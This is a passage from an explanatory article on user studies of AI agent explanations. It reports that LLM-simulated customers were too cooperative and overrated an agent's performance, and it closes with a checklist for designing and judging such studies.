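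Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring satisfaction or trust. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers of the same airline and shop agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale. On an index of similarity to real users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

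The choice of model also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing one Claude model with another as the simulated customer shifted the same agent's measured success rate by nearly nine percentage points. Running either model a thousand times would give a very precise figure, but it wouldn't show how a thousand people would react. A study of overreliance depends on how people respond to an agent's mistakes, which is one of the things these simulations got wrong.

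### A checklist for designing or judging a study

Gyevnar and Towers recommend first deciding who an explanation is for and what purpose it serves, because an explanation that helps a developer find a fault may not help a passenger decide whether to trust the agent.

- **Purpose:** Who is the explanation for, and what should they be able to do after reading it?
- **Fidelity:** Did the researchers check that the explanation is true of the agent before they showed it to anyone?
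- **Task:** Does the question have a correct answer that the explanation doesn't simply give away?
- **Failures:** Do some of the agents or decisions deserve rejection, and do the results show correct acceptances and correct rejections separately?
- **Comparison:** Did the other group get a serious alternative, such as a plain sentence, an old screenshot or a chance to experiment?
- **Baselines:** How well would someone do by guessing, or by always accepting the agent's choice?
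- **Numbers:** Did the researchers work out the sample size in advance, count people instead of answers, and report whom they excluded?
- **Opinions:** Are ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence set beside what people got right?
- **Simulated users:** If a model took part, did real people confirm the result?
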